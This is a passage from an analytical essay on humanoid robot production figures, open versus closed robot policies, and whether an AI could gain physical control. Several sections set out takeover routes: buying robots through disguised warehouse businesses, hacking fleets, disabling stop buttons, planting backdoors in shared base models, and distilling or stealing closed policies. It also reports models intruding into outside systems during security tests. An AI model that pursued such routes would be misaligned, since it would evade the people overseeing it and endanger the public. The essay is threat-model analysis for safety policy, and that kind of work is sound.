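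Estimates differ partly because only some count machines with two arms on a wheeled base as humanoids. In January Unitree published its own figures for 2025, which were well above several outside estimates, and stressed that they covered only "pure" humanoids. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* reports that Unitree made more than 6,500 of these and shipped more than 5,500, so totals also depend on whether a count measures production or shipments. Counts may also leave out robots that a company keeps for itself. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China, as reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), exclude prototypes, trial orders and internal use.

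Small manufacturers probably explain most of the gap between IDC's and Counterpoint's totals. IDC counts fewer robots from the two largest companies than Counterpoint does, but its total is higher, so it must have counted about 11,000 from all other companies, compared with Counterpoint's 5,000.

The count of 40,000 is hard to reconcile with the others. Even on Counterpoint's figures, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped only about 16,700. The remaining Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 23,000, yet by Counterpoint's count the third-largest, Galbot, shipped about 1,100. AgiBot's own records fit the lower counts better. It had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The Committee of 100 probably counted a broader class of machine.

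Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint has since put humanoid shipments for the first nine months of 2026 at more than 38,000, so its forecast of just over 50,000 for the year looks likely to be met and perhaps a little low. Many of these robots are small. IDC found that only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). A robot the height of a child can't reach or lift everything that a mechanic can.

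### How many of them are working?

A company can ship a robot that never does any useful work. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker Linkerbot, estimates that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), he told Bloomberg in October that the number actually working was in the low thousands and that most of the rest had gone into entertainment. This is one person's estimate, but Zhou sells parts to the industry and has no obvious reason to play it down.

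Most of the sales figures support him. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours. It found that 69% still went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint estimated that manufacturing received 13% of shipments and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months.

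Two estimates are much higher. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports Smart Analytics Global's finding that more than 70% of shipments were for "industrial and commercial" use, and Nexithon Technologies cites an HSBC analyst's estimate that factories account for about half of Chinese demand. The word "commercial" may explain some of the difference, since it could include robots that greet shoppers or are hired to dance at company parties. But these estimates can't all be right, and none of them measures how much a robot does after it arrives.

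Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoids, offers the closest look at that. Nexithon Technologies, summarizing the company's prospectus and investor slides, gives these figures:

- **Revenue:** $174,362 in the first half of 2026, with no robot sales.
- **Sites:** nine that customers have committed to, with a target of up to 25 by the end of 2027.
- **Robots at GXO:** three. GXO is the logistics company whose warehouse in Georgia is Agility's best-known site, and Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes there since 2024.
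- **Orders:** more than $300 million, all for 1,000 robots that a single customer with ties to Agility will rent for three years, provided that the robots meet set milestones.

Very few humanoid robots are at work, and the counts are uncertain. Agility, one of the most experienced humanoid companies in the world, seems to have a few dozen at work at most, while Chinese makers ship thousands a month. Agility's slides list eight robots at the car-parts maker Schaeffler, but Schaeffler says it has three. Neither Agility nor GXO has published how many totes a robot moves in an hour.

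### If output keeps doubling

Small numbers can grow quickly. If makers produce 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and multiply their output by g every year, the total they have made after n more years is 50,000 × (gⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(g − 1). The table shows the result for output that doubles (g = 2) and output that quadruples (g = 4):

| End of year | Total made if output doubles yearly | Total made if output quadruples yearly |
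|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2028 | 350,000 | 1.05 million |
| 2030 | 1.55 million | 17 million |
| 2032 | 6.35 million | 273 million |
| 2034 | 25.6 million | |
| 2036 | 102 million | |

The total would pass 100 million robots in 2036 if it doubled every year, and in 2032 if it quadrupled every year. With yearly doubling, the 9 million robots that could replace 30 million people at human speed would exist in 2033. If the robots worked at a fifth of human speed, an AI would need 43 million of them, which would exist in 2035, so the slower speed would delay it by only two years. Because the growth is exponential, the exact number needed matters less than how long the growth can last.

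This calculation ignores scrapping, which matters little while growth is this fast. If every robot wore out after five years, the lifetime Agility assumes for Digit, about 99 million of the 102 million would still be working at the end of 2036, because makers would have built half of them that year. Scrapping would matter much more once growth slowed.

A bigger assumption is that supply chains and customers keep up. Makers would have to build 51 million humanoids in 2036. On the faster path, they would have to build 205 million in 2032, more than twice the number of cars and trucks the world builds in a year.

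Lee estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first fully capable robot to 100 million of them. If output doubled every year from 2026, the total would reach 100 million in about 10 years. Reaching it in 20 years would require output to grow by about 37% a year, which is still several times faster than output of industrial arms has grown. But today's humanoids are not fully capable, so by Lee's definition the 10 to 20 years have not started.

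Counterpoint expects robot shipments in 2026 to be about three times those of 2025. Forecasts have tended to be too low. In 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030, but makers shipped more than that in the first nine months of 2026. IDC predicted in April that 2030 shipments would exceed 510,000, and by September it had raised that to more than 750,000.

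IDC's new figure is close to the 800,000 that yearly doubling would give for 2030. Longer-range forecasts fall well below the doubling path. Koetsier reports in *Top 10 Humanoid Robot Companies By Shipments Revealed* that Omdia now expects 2.6 million shipments in 2035, about a tenth of what doubling would produce. Growth from a few thousand robots is a poor guide to growth from millions, so such a slowdown seems reasonable to expect unless robots start building robots.

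### The industrial explosion

That exception is the subject of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. Its authors, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, ask what would happen to physical production after AI could do all cognitive work. They expect three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** People still supply the hands, but AI does the planning, engineering and training. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
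2. **Robots replace the workers.** Robot factories build more robots and more factories. With today's physical technology, Davidson and Hadshar think the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. **Very small machines take over production.** These might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

Yearly doubling in the second stage is a much stronger claim than yearly doubling of humanoid sales. Humanoid makers can double their output today by buying more from other industries, because they buy only a small share of what those industries sell. In the second stage, the mines, steelworks, power plants and machine-tool factories have to double too.

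One reason to think this possible is that a self-copying economy could leave out most of what people buy. It would not need restaurants, schools or hospitals, and would consist mainly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers. Judging by statistics on American jobs, more than half of the tasks in those industries would be unnecessary without people or could be done from a remote computer. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cranes and trucks, 8% involve looking at something or reading an instrument, and about a third need movement and skilled hands.

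Half of that manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit robots. Field work makes up 32%, and installation, maintenance and repair make up the other 18%. This last group is the hardest to automate because repairs are rarely routine and often have to be done in cramped spaces. Some factory work is also hard to automate. People still assemble nearly all wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and other machines, because robots struggle to handle loose cable. A robot factory would still need people for this work unless it could automate it.

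*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a similar build-up in 2028. In the scenario, superhuman AI systems design new robots early that year, and a leading AI company buys and converts car factories. Converting a tenth of American car production might yield 100,000 robots a month. Output is on course for a million a month by the middle of the year, though this includes driverless vehicles and assembly equipment as well as humanoids.

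A million robots a month is 240 times the humanoid output of 2026, so to be on schedule the industry would have to grow about fifteenfold a year for two years. Sales figures show no sign of such growth. But the scenario assumes that superhuman engineers with nearly unlimited money will produce the robots, so the date depends on when such engineers exist, not on existing trends in robotics. At the end of 2025, the team behind the scenario released a model that moved full automation of coding several years later, and in 2026 they moved their own estimates earlier again.

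Lee extrapolates from companies run by people, while Davidson, Hadshar and Kokotajlo assume that AI has already removed the shortage of engineers and managers. This difference explains much of their disagreement. If AI does remove that shortage, only physical limits would still slow the growth in the number of robots.

### What could slow the growth

Gears and motors are likely to become scarce early. A humanoid has about 30 powered joints, not counting its hands, and nearly every joint needs a motor and a precision gear or screw. An industrial arm typically has six joints. The 50,000 humanoids of 2026 need about 1.5 million sets of joint parts, compared with about 4 million for all the industrial arms that factories install this year. If the number of humanoids doubled every year, they would need 6 million sets in 2028, more than this year's arms, and 1.5 billion in 2036. Suppliers would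 have to build many new plants, and they would first need other specialized firms to make the grinding machines that cut precise gears and screws.

The motors also need strong magnets, usually made with rare-earth metals. At 2 kilograms per robot, building 51 million humanoids in a year would take about 100,000 tonnes of magnets. The world produces in the low hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, and makers of electric cars and wind turbines already compete for them. China makes about nine-tenths of the supply. After it restricted exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said the shortage was affecting Tesla's Optimus humanoid.

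Factories may take less time to build than skeptics think. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from bare ground to finished cars in under a year. But a chip factory usually takes several years, and its equipment comes from companies with long waiting lists. If a self-copying economy has to include chip factories, it can't double in much less time than it takes to build one, unless it has a stockpile of chips.

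Electricity to run the robots seems a minor obstacle. A hundred million robots that each drew 500 watts around the clock would use 50 gigawatts, less than 2% of what the world generates. Making the steel, aluminum and chips for them would take more electricity.

For now demand is a tighter limit than any of these. Agility designed its Oregon factory to make up to 10,000 robots a year but has so far built about ten of its newest model. According to Nexithon Technologies, GXO's chief executive says its humanoids have not yet earned a return and may need a couple more years to do so. Investors have become more cautious too. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid companies. The International Federation of Robotics does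 not expect mass adoption of humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term, though many of its members sell the conventional robot arms that humanoids would compete with.

An AI trying to take over would not need its robots to be profitable, but someone would have to pay for them. At the current average price of just under $30,000, 9 million humanoids would cost about $270 billion. A large government or a few companies could afford that over several years, but none of them could place such a large order without attracting attention.

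Nearly all the orders would also go to China. By IDC's count, Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Chinese customers bought about 78%, leaving about 5,500 for everyone else. An AI whose power stations and data centers were in the United States would depend on Chinese exports for its robots, and either government could stop the trade. Within China, the robots, their parts and the factories that make them are already close together, so an industrial explosion there would depend less on international trade.

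### What open policies add

Open robot policies could increase demand for robots and so lead people to make more gears and magnets, though the policies can't make these parts themselves. Most humanoids do little useful work today, and people would have more reason to buy ones that did more. A small manufacturer that can't afford its own AI researchers can adapt a free policy and sell a robot that works on arrival. If humanoids that now perform on stage could work in warehouses instead, demand would no longer be the main limit on production, and parts would run short sooner.

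Open policies could also let people do more with the robots they already own, since a policy can be copied in minutes while a new robot takes months to build and ship. If the number of humanoids doubled every year, there would be about 1.5 million by the end of 2030. If a policy good enough for general maintenance appeared then, owners might be able to use it without waiting for a new generation of robots. Part of Lee's 10 to 20 years would already have passed, the factories would be running, and the robots would already have been built.

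How large a part robots could play depends on their hardware, which a download can't improve. Somebody would also have to fine-tune the policy for each model of robot. The 5 million industrial arms would take even longer, because many have neither cameras nor a computer fast enough to run a large policy, and people would have to install these at each work cell. The International Federation of Robotics expects AI to spread widely among conventional robots over the next five to ten years, which is much slower than a download.

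## Could an AI get control of robots that people own?

Even the best robot policy is useless to an AI without robots, and nearly every robot belongs to somebody. An AI could try to buy robots through people or companies acting for it, gain owners' trust and be put in charge of their fleets, or hack into robots. Buying robots and gaining trust are slow but need not alarm anyone. Hacking could be quick, but the owners would soon try to regain control.

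### Buying robots through a company

Lee thinks an AI that tried to build a robot army would get caught. In the discussion of his essay in Understanding AI, he imagined giving the AI a trillion dollars and the online equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it could turn them into enough military force to win a war.

A large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. It would also need many skilled workers, who would figure out what they were building. Some of them would tell the government, which would probably close the factory before the army was big enough to be dangerous. On a remote island, the builders might spend years on ports and airports before starting on the factory, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered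 around the world could secretly produce a lot of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war also takes heavy weapons, which need bigger sites. He grants that an AI smarter than he is might think of something he can't.

The argument works well for a factory that makes killer robots, because such a factory can't easily pass for anything else. But a factory that makes warehouse robots would need no disguise. Its chief executive could tell officials exactly what it makes, and its workers would have nothing to report. The same humanoid might carry boxes or guard a door depending on the policy it runs, so no one inspecting the factory could tell what the AI meant to do with the robots later. Open policies make this easier because the company could fine-tune a downloaded model in private, without a software supplier who might ask questions.

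The number of robots might not make people suspicious of the company either. An order for millions of humanoids would certainly attract attention, but Amazon's warehouses are full of robots, and people don't see them as a military threat.

Part of Lee's argument still holds. Tanks and missiles still look like weapons, so a chain of ordinary businesses would do more to supply an AI with mechanics than with soldiers. The businesses would also need people with legal standing to sign leases and employ staff, as Luna's shop did. They would have to rent the robots out or put them to work themselves, because customers would control any robots they bought. The work would have to make money unless the AI could afford losses. Meanwhile, the robots would be doing normal warehouse work, so people might not become suspicious until the robots did something else. By then, a great many could be in place.

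### Owners who put an AI in charge

Companies already let software direct robots, mostly within narrow limits. *Destro AI Lands $8M for Warehouse Robot Coordination* (Blake, 2026) describes a program, used by the logistics company Yusen, that assigns warehouse jobs in real time to several kinds of robot and to human workers. *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Amazon has a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts. Waymo gives the software in its cars more control, letting it reject advice from the company's human assistants.

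Some of these systems only advise, such as Project Eluna, an AI agent that helps the people running Amazon's warehouses make decisions. Amazon announced it in October 2025 along with Blue Jay, which coordinated several robot arms (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay by February 2026, so an owner can still abandon such a system within months.

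None of this gives an AI much power over its owner. A program that assigns jobs can send a robot to a shelf, but it can't make the robot do work it lacks the skill to do. If better robot policies let every robot in a warehouse do most manual jobs, the program assigning those jobs would control something like a workforce, and owners might well want a capable general-purpose AI in that role.

Armed forces have let AI control some weapons. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI-controlled drones designed to kill were already in use, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat. More automation would remove the need for soldiers' support, which is a check on power separate from the need for people to do repairs. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety laboratory, argue that a coup now needs the support of thousands of soldiers, whereas in a sufficiently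 automated army only a few people at the top would have to agree. They are thinking mainly of human plotters, but an AI that already ran the army's machines might not need anyone's agreement.

Very few people could also end up controlling civilian fleets. Robots need factories, supply chains and service centers, which Alt and colleagues expect to favor a small number of very large companies. An AI would then need to win the trust of only those companies to reach most of the world's robots. The companies would also find it harder over time to take back control, because people forget how to do work that machines have taken over, and a building laid out for machines may no longer suit people.

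Lee, who wants to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do it. One reader of his essay in Understanding AI suggested that only on-site operators be allowed to control repair robots, with at most ten robots per operator. A million working robots would then have at least 100,000 people beside them. But at 99.9% reliability, one attendant could look after about 80 robots, so the rule would require about eight times as many people as the work did, and owners would have a strong reason to cheat. Another reader pointed out that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot connects wirelessly to the internet, and preferred to ban robots with human-level dexterity. Those robots would be easier to spot, but banning them would give up most of what makes robots useful.

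### Breaking into robots

Security researchers have found serious flaws in robots that people can buy. In September 2025, two researchers disclosed a flaw in four Unitree models, including two humanoids. It gave an intruder complete control of a robot, and an attack could then spread to other robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. Later that year, speakers at a congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, said that a flaw in online management services had let them take over any Unitree G1 connected to the internet.

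Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes another G1 flaw, which a researcher published in August 2026 and Unitree has largely fixed. It also reports three serious flaws in a robot dog that armed forces use. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix for them.

A new public database lists 255 flaws in robots. Its organizers found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of them, about half, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have unconfirmed fixes, and a list of known flaws doesn't show how often anyone exploits them. Still, robot makers seem to be well behind software companies at fixing their products.

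AI can do some of this security work itself. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), an AI tool examined three consumer robots and found 38 flaws. The flaws in one of them would have let an intruder send commands to more than 260 robots that were online at the time. Makers can use such tools too, but a robot stays vulnerable to a known flaw until its maker has written a fix and the robot has received it.

General-purpose models have also entered computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models did this to outside organizations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. These cases are evidence of ability more than of any wish to seize things, and access to a company's computers is not the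 same as control of its robots. But an AI that could enter a company's fleet-management system might not have to break into the robots one by one.

An AI's gain would depend on which robots it controlled. Complete control of a robot vacuum gives an intruder a camera and a small vehicle. Humanoids have hands, but most are in laboratories, classrooms and shows, and an AI would still need a policy good enough to use those hands.

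### Keeping a stolen fleet running

An AI that seized a fleet would have to keep control of it, and people nearby could make that difficult. They could press the emergency stop, take out a battery, lock a door or cut power to the charging docks. Agility's Digit runs for two to three hours on a charge under heavy use, so if a warehouse manager switched off the docks at noon, most of the robots would probably stop by mid-afternoon.

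Robots spread over many places would be harder to stop. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down a fleet may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and homes in person, which limits how fast anyone can respond. They also warn that robots with hands could tamper with their own safety mechanisms. A robot able to replace a circuit board could presumably disconnect another robot's stop button, and robots that had taken over a site could guard its power supply. But the robots would need to do all this before the people there reacted, and today's robots often fail at much simpler jobs.

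Spare parts would become a problem within weeks or months, because robot hands wear out and the people who make and fit new ones would stop once they knew an AI controlled the robots. A stolen fleet might therefore be useful for a short attack, or for holding a building, well before it could maintain a power grid.

If the AI killed everyone first, it would remove anyone who could press a stop button, along with the people who make the robots' parts. An AI that wanted to outlast people would do better to have owners install the robots, workshops and stocks of parts for it. Owners would have to trust the AI for years to do that, so breaking into the robots would not be enough.

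### Policies that run on the robot

An open policy such as Praxis-1 can run without the maker's servers. Robots that get their movement commands from the same remote server are all exposed to anyone who gets into it. Running the policy locally removes this central point of failure.

Replacing the policy gives the owner only limited protection, because the robot may still use the maker's servers for other things. The speakers at the CCC congress described a weakness in the services that manage the robots, and replacing the policy would not have fixed that weakness. To be safe from such a flaw, the owner would also have to disconnect the robot from those services.

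Disconnecting robots also has a drawback, because the connection an intruder could use to command every robot at once also lets the maker repair them all at once. Modern Robotics describes a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums that let one vacuum send commands to others. Shark fixed it on its own servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything. If the flaw had been in the vacuums' own software, each vacuum would have needed an update, and some owners would never have installed it.

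Running policies locally also helps an AI that has already bought or stolen some robots, because someone has to find the robots or cut off their power to stop them.

### One base model in many robots

Open policies may make robots more alike. Fine-tuning a good free model costs much less than training one from scratch, so many manufacturers may start from the same few models. Suppose ten manufacturers have 10,000 robots each. If each trained its own model, a flaw in one would affect 10,000 robots, but a flaw in a base model that all ten used would affect 100,000 if it survived fine-tuning.

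Hidden flaws planted in a robot's AI model can persist after fine-tuning, according to research surveyed by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, which covers attacks on robots that run on large AI models. An attacker can design such a flaw so that the robot behaves normally until a particular condition occurs, so a manufacturer could test the robot on its usual tasks, get good results, and ship it with the flaw. Liu and colleagues recommend checking where a model and its training data came from, and testing whether flaws persist after fine-tuning. They caution that the number of papers about an attack doesn't show how likely it is in practice.

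An AI might find an accidental flaw in a popular model, or plant one in a model it helped to train. Either would give it influence over robots it could never have bought. But it would usually still need a way to trigger the flaw in each robot, and the flaw might only make the robots fail, since it is much easier to make 100,000 robots drop what they are holding than to get them to repair an electrical transformer.

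The risk comes from many robots sharing a model, whether or not its weights are public. If one company supplied a closed policy to all ten manufacturers, a flaw in it would spread just as widely, though the company could send them all a corrected version. Publishing the weights lets independent researchers look for the flaw, and also lets an attacker study the model in private for as long as it likes. If the researchers find the flaw first, each manufacturer has to fine-tune and test a corrected model for its own robots, and someone has to install it in person on any robot whose owner has taken it offline.

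## Would keeping robot policies closed keep AI dependent on people?

Nobody can close the policies that developers have already published, but those policies go out of date quickly, as π0's place near the bottom of the RoboLab leaderboard shows. If every developer stopped publishing now, an AI that needed a policy would soon have only old ones to use. All of them would have to stop, because Xiaomi's releases would still be available if only the American companies did. Even then, the effect would depend on how closed providers used their control and what the AI could use instead.

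### What a closed provider can do

A company that runs its policy on its own servers receives a request every time a robot needs new movements. It can refuse a customer, record what the robots saw and did, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the policy. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over that version of the model. For example, Runway published the weights of Praxis-1, and a service called Reactor runs a hosted copy. If Reactor turned a customer away, the customer could download the same model.

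A provider that keeps its policy closed could also check each movement before allowing it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for general-purpose models that control robots. A second, faster model uses the camera images to approve or reject the user's instruction, then each proposed action, and then risky steps such as opening the gripper. In simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, caused or risked harm in 11.2% of 276 runs without the check and in none of 276 runs with it. A provider could make such a check compulsory, but anyone running a downloaded policy could leave it out.

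The check looks for dangers in the scene, such as a phone about to go into a bowl of water. It would not reveal a customer's sinister reason for wanting robots if those robots stacked boxes all day.

Providers also may not use the control they have. Zhu and colleagues also tested two rented policies on 13 simulated tasks, three times each. PokeBot's RoboAPI rarely refused a harmful instruction, and it caused or risked harm in 59% of runs, partly because it moved the arm badly. Dream Labs' Dream API caused no harm but succeeded safely in only 28% of runs. These results are rough because the tasks had to differ slightly from those used to test the other models.

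### Renting a closed policy

Both of those services appeared in October 2026, as did one from Physical Intelligence that fine-tunes a π model on a customer's robot data and then runs it for the customer. An AI with money and a company acting for it could rent a policy this way. The choice is still narrow, since the Dream API works only with two-armed robots and RoboAPI only with certain arms and cameras. Zhu and colleagues could not get either to work with their own robot.

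The best reason to think that closing policies would help is that a provider can stop renting them out at any time. If people realized that an AI was using rented policies against them, a few employees could cut off all its robots within minutes. The AI would then lose its robots as soon as it lost people's cooperation, much as in the argument from human hands.

An AI that planned ahead could get around a closed policy. While it was still a customer, it could record the images it sent and the movements it got back, and train its own policy to imitate them. It could also try to steal the policy's weights from the provider's servers. The provider might notice a customer collecting movements on a large scale, but a customer with a thousand robots would receive that many anyway.

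### Controlling the robot directly

A capable general-purpose AI model may not need a separate robot policy. It can look at the camera images, choose where the gripper should go next, and use ordinary software to calculate the joint angles. Closing robot policies would not remove this ability.

Language models could barely control robots directly until September 2026. In January, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reported that an agent built on Claude succeeded in 85% to 96% of its attempts on three simulated benchmarks, but it had access to the simulator's internal data, which no real robot has. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on several robot bodies. When the models chose an arm's movements themselves, they fully completed at most 5.5% of a set of simulated tasks.

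In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each of the 42 simulated tasks in RoboDojo, without training it on any of them. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, and 0.9% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, which had the same controls as GPT-6 Astra. The lead came from tasks that rewarded understanding. GPT-6 Astra completed an equation in 40% of attempts, which no trained policy ever did, but it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. Across all precision tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 4% of the time.

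Several groups have since tried such models on real robots. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them on the same two-armed robot in six tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. The models had 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and earned credit for partial progress. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, with Claude Opus 5.5 just behind.

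Most of that credit came from unfinished tasks. The five strongest models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but in 180 attempts to stand up two bottles, the models stood one up six times and never both. They could not undo some mistakes, such as when one squeezed a pen lid and it shot out of reach. With more time, the models might finish more often. Leet and colleagues describe an earlier test by Jia and colleagues, who let GPT-6 Astra write its own control programs and spend tens of minutes on each task. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which included assembly and towel folding.

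*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers the widest range of robots, eight, from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid. People described each robot to the model but gave it no demonstrations. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search tasks. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which suggests it would struggle to replace servers, since much of that work is plugging in cables.

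GPT-6 Astra can also damage the robot it controls. Leet and colleagues report that Zhang's group stopped its real-robot tests after 33 attempts because the model kept commanding unsafe movements that broke hardware. In another test, it knocked over a shelf. On a robot with jointed hands, it strained the fingers until they reached 62 °C, the limit the model had set itself. An AI with no people to repair its robots could not keep them working through many such accidents.

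Slowness is an equally serious problem. Zhu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA study in which GPT-6 Astra beat π0.5 on RoboLab-120 but took about 285 times as long to respond to each call. On the humanoid, a single handling task took over an hour, about 90% of which was the model's reasoning. Most simulators pause while the model reasons, so simulated scores don't reflect the delay. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes a simulated kitchen that kept running while the model reasoned. The model correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for another 90 seconds and the egg burned. Many repairs could tolerate that delay, but not urgent ones such as fixing a burst steam pipe.

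In Leet and colleagues' tests, the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, and the best working speed more than quadrupled. The score can't keep doubling, because one more doubling would bring it close to 100%. How soon the models can do precise work matters more, but four months of results on six tasks are too little to predict that.

One advantage of direct control is that the model can use touch readings, which most downloaded policies don't take. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on five simulated tasks that depended on touch. It succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone and 50% of the time when it also received the forces on the gripper as written numbers. But on 24 simulated tasks with a humanoid's jointed hands, it succeeded only 19% of the time, compared with a reported 37%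 for π0.5.

### Training a policy, or doing without one

An AI could also train its own policy. The research and large collections of robot recordings are public, and training takes little computing power by the standards of an AI company. To prevent an AI from doing this, developers would have to stop publishing data and methods as well as weights, and much of that material is already public.

AI systems can already do part of this work. Leet and colleagues report that the models in Berman's tests controlled robots more reliably when they could write code and train and direct policies than when they chose each movement themselves. Zhu and colleagues mention two research systems, ENPIRE and RoboFoundry, in which AI agents improve their own robot policies or the software around those policies. Michael suggests that frontier models could also help people build realistic training simulations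 faster.

Direct control could supply some of the missing data. Even if GPT-6 Astra takes an hour to complete a task, a small, fast policy can learn from the recording once the pauses are cut out. This works only for tasks that GPT-6 Astra can already do, so it would not have helped with the plugs.

For repetitive work, an AI may not need a learned policy. Engineers program most industrial arms by hand, and a model that writes good code could presumably do the same. The arms can be very precise, as long as every part arrives in the right place. But somebody has to build the work cell that puts them there, and a programmed arm can't handle a fault that nobody expected. Conventional automation could therefore replace open policies in much of a factory, but in very little of the repair work outside it.

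### A good planner and a superhuman researcher

Suppose an AI plans well but is weak at robotics research. It has robots and can identify which part of a pump to replace, but it can't train a policy to turn the bolts. Downloading a policy would give it that skill.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* measured something close to this on the RoboDojo benchmark. The policy was π0.5, fine-tuned on RoboDojo's demonstrations. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra could also study the demonstrations beforehand and write itself notes and small programs.

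| Who controlled the simulated robot | Success rate | Tokens used by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, correcting π0.5 | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| GPT-6 Astra with its notes | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| GPT-6 Astra with its notes, correcting π0.5 | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

The open policy π0.5 nearly doubled the success rate of GPT-6 Astra, which already had good notes. It helped only because GPT-6 Astra could change the movements π0.5 proposed. When GPT-6 Astra only set goals and left the movements to π0.5, success fell to 5.8%. The robot maker Galbot also combined the two in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) and reached 48% on part of RoboDojo. In its tests, using the policy reduced the reasoning needed, and token use over 50 test runs fell from 1.13 billion to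 625 million.

A download alone would achieve less than these figures suggest, because somebody had to supply demonstrations for the fine-tuning. The figures also don't show that the policy must be open, since a rented π0.5 would have worked just as well until the provider cut off access.

An AI better at robotics research than the best people could read the published papers, generate its own data, and train a policy superior to anything on the internet. An open policy might save it a few months, but that would matter little if it had to wait years for enough robots, because it could train its own policy while factories built them. It would need some robots to test its work, but so would an AI that started from a downloaded policy. Both would need robot bodies, so closing robot policies would slow the more capable AI only by slowing the production of robots.

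At the end of 2026, the evidence fits the planner much better. General-purpose models understand tasks that trained policies do not, but they fail at handling plugs and tubes. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) found that employees with no robotics expertise programmed a robot dog in about half the time with Claude's help. In a later round, Claude did much more by itself but still struggled to move a beach ball precisely, and Anthropic noted that none of the tasks required it to develop a low-level control policy. ENPIRE and RoboFoundry show that AI agents can do some robotics research, but this is well short of outperforming the best human researchers.

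Open policies therefore probably make a difference today, but it is harder to say for how long. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes models as on track to use off-the-shelf robots nearly as easily as coding agents use software. If that happens, an AI would be less likely to need a downloaded policy for simple jobs, though it might still need one for fast or delicate work. If AI systems also become excellent at robotics research, keeping the weights closed will soon matter little.

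### What openness gives everyone else

Closing policies would also have drawbacks. Runway argues that hardware developers need to be able to "run, inspect and adapt" a model on their own terms, and free policies are likely to increase demand for robots. If open policies speed up the whole industry, there will be more robots by the time a very capable AI exists. That is the main benefit of openness for the superhuman researcher, which lacks robots.

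Safety researchers benefit more directly from open policies. Much of the evidence on what happens when a strong planner gets a robot policy comes from tests with π0.5, which anyone can download. Zhu and colleagues could not add their safety check to the two rented services, because those services return only movements and customers can't alter the software around them. People who want to defend a power station against robots running a popular open policy can download the policy and find out what makes it fail. They could not do this with a closed policy unless the provider agreed, though an attacker who had stolen the policy could.

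These benefits don't require immediate release. A developer could let outside researchers test a policy for some months before publishing it, and could still refuse customers during that time. But robot policies improve so quickly that a year's delay would make most of them much less useful to manufacturers.

### Safety assessments of language models

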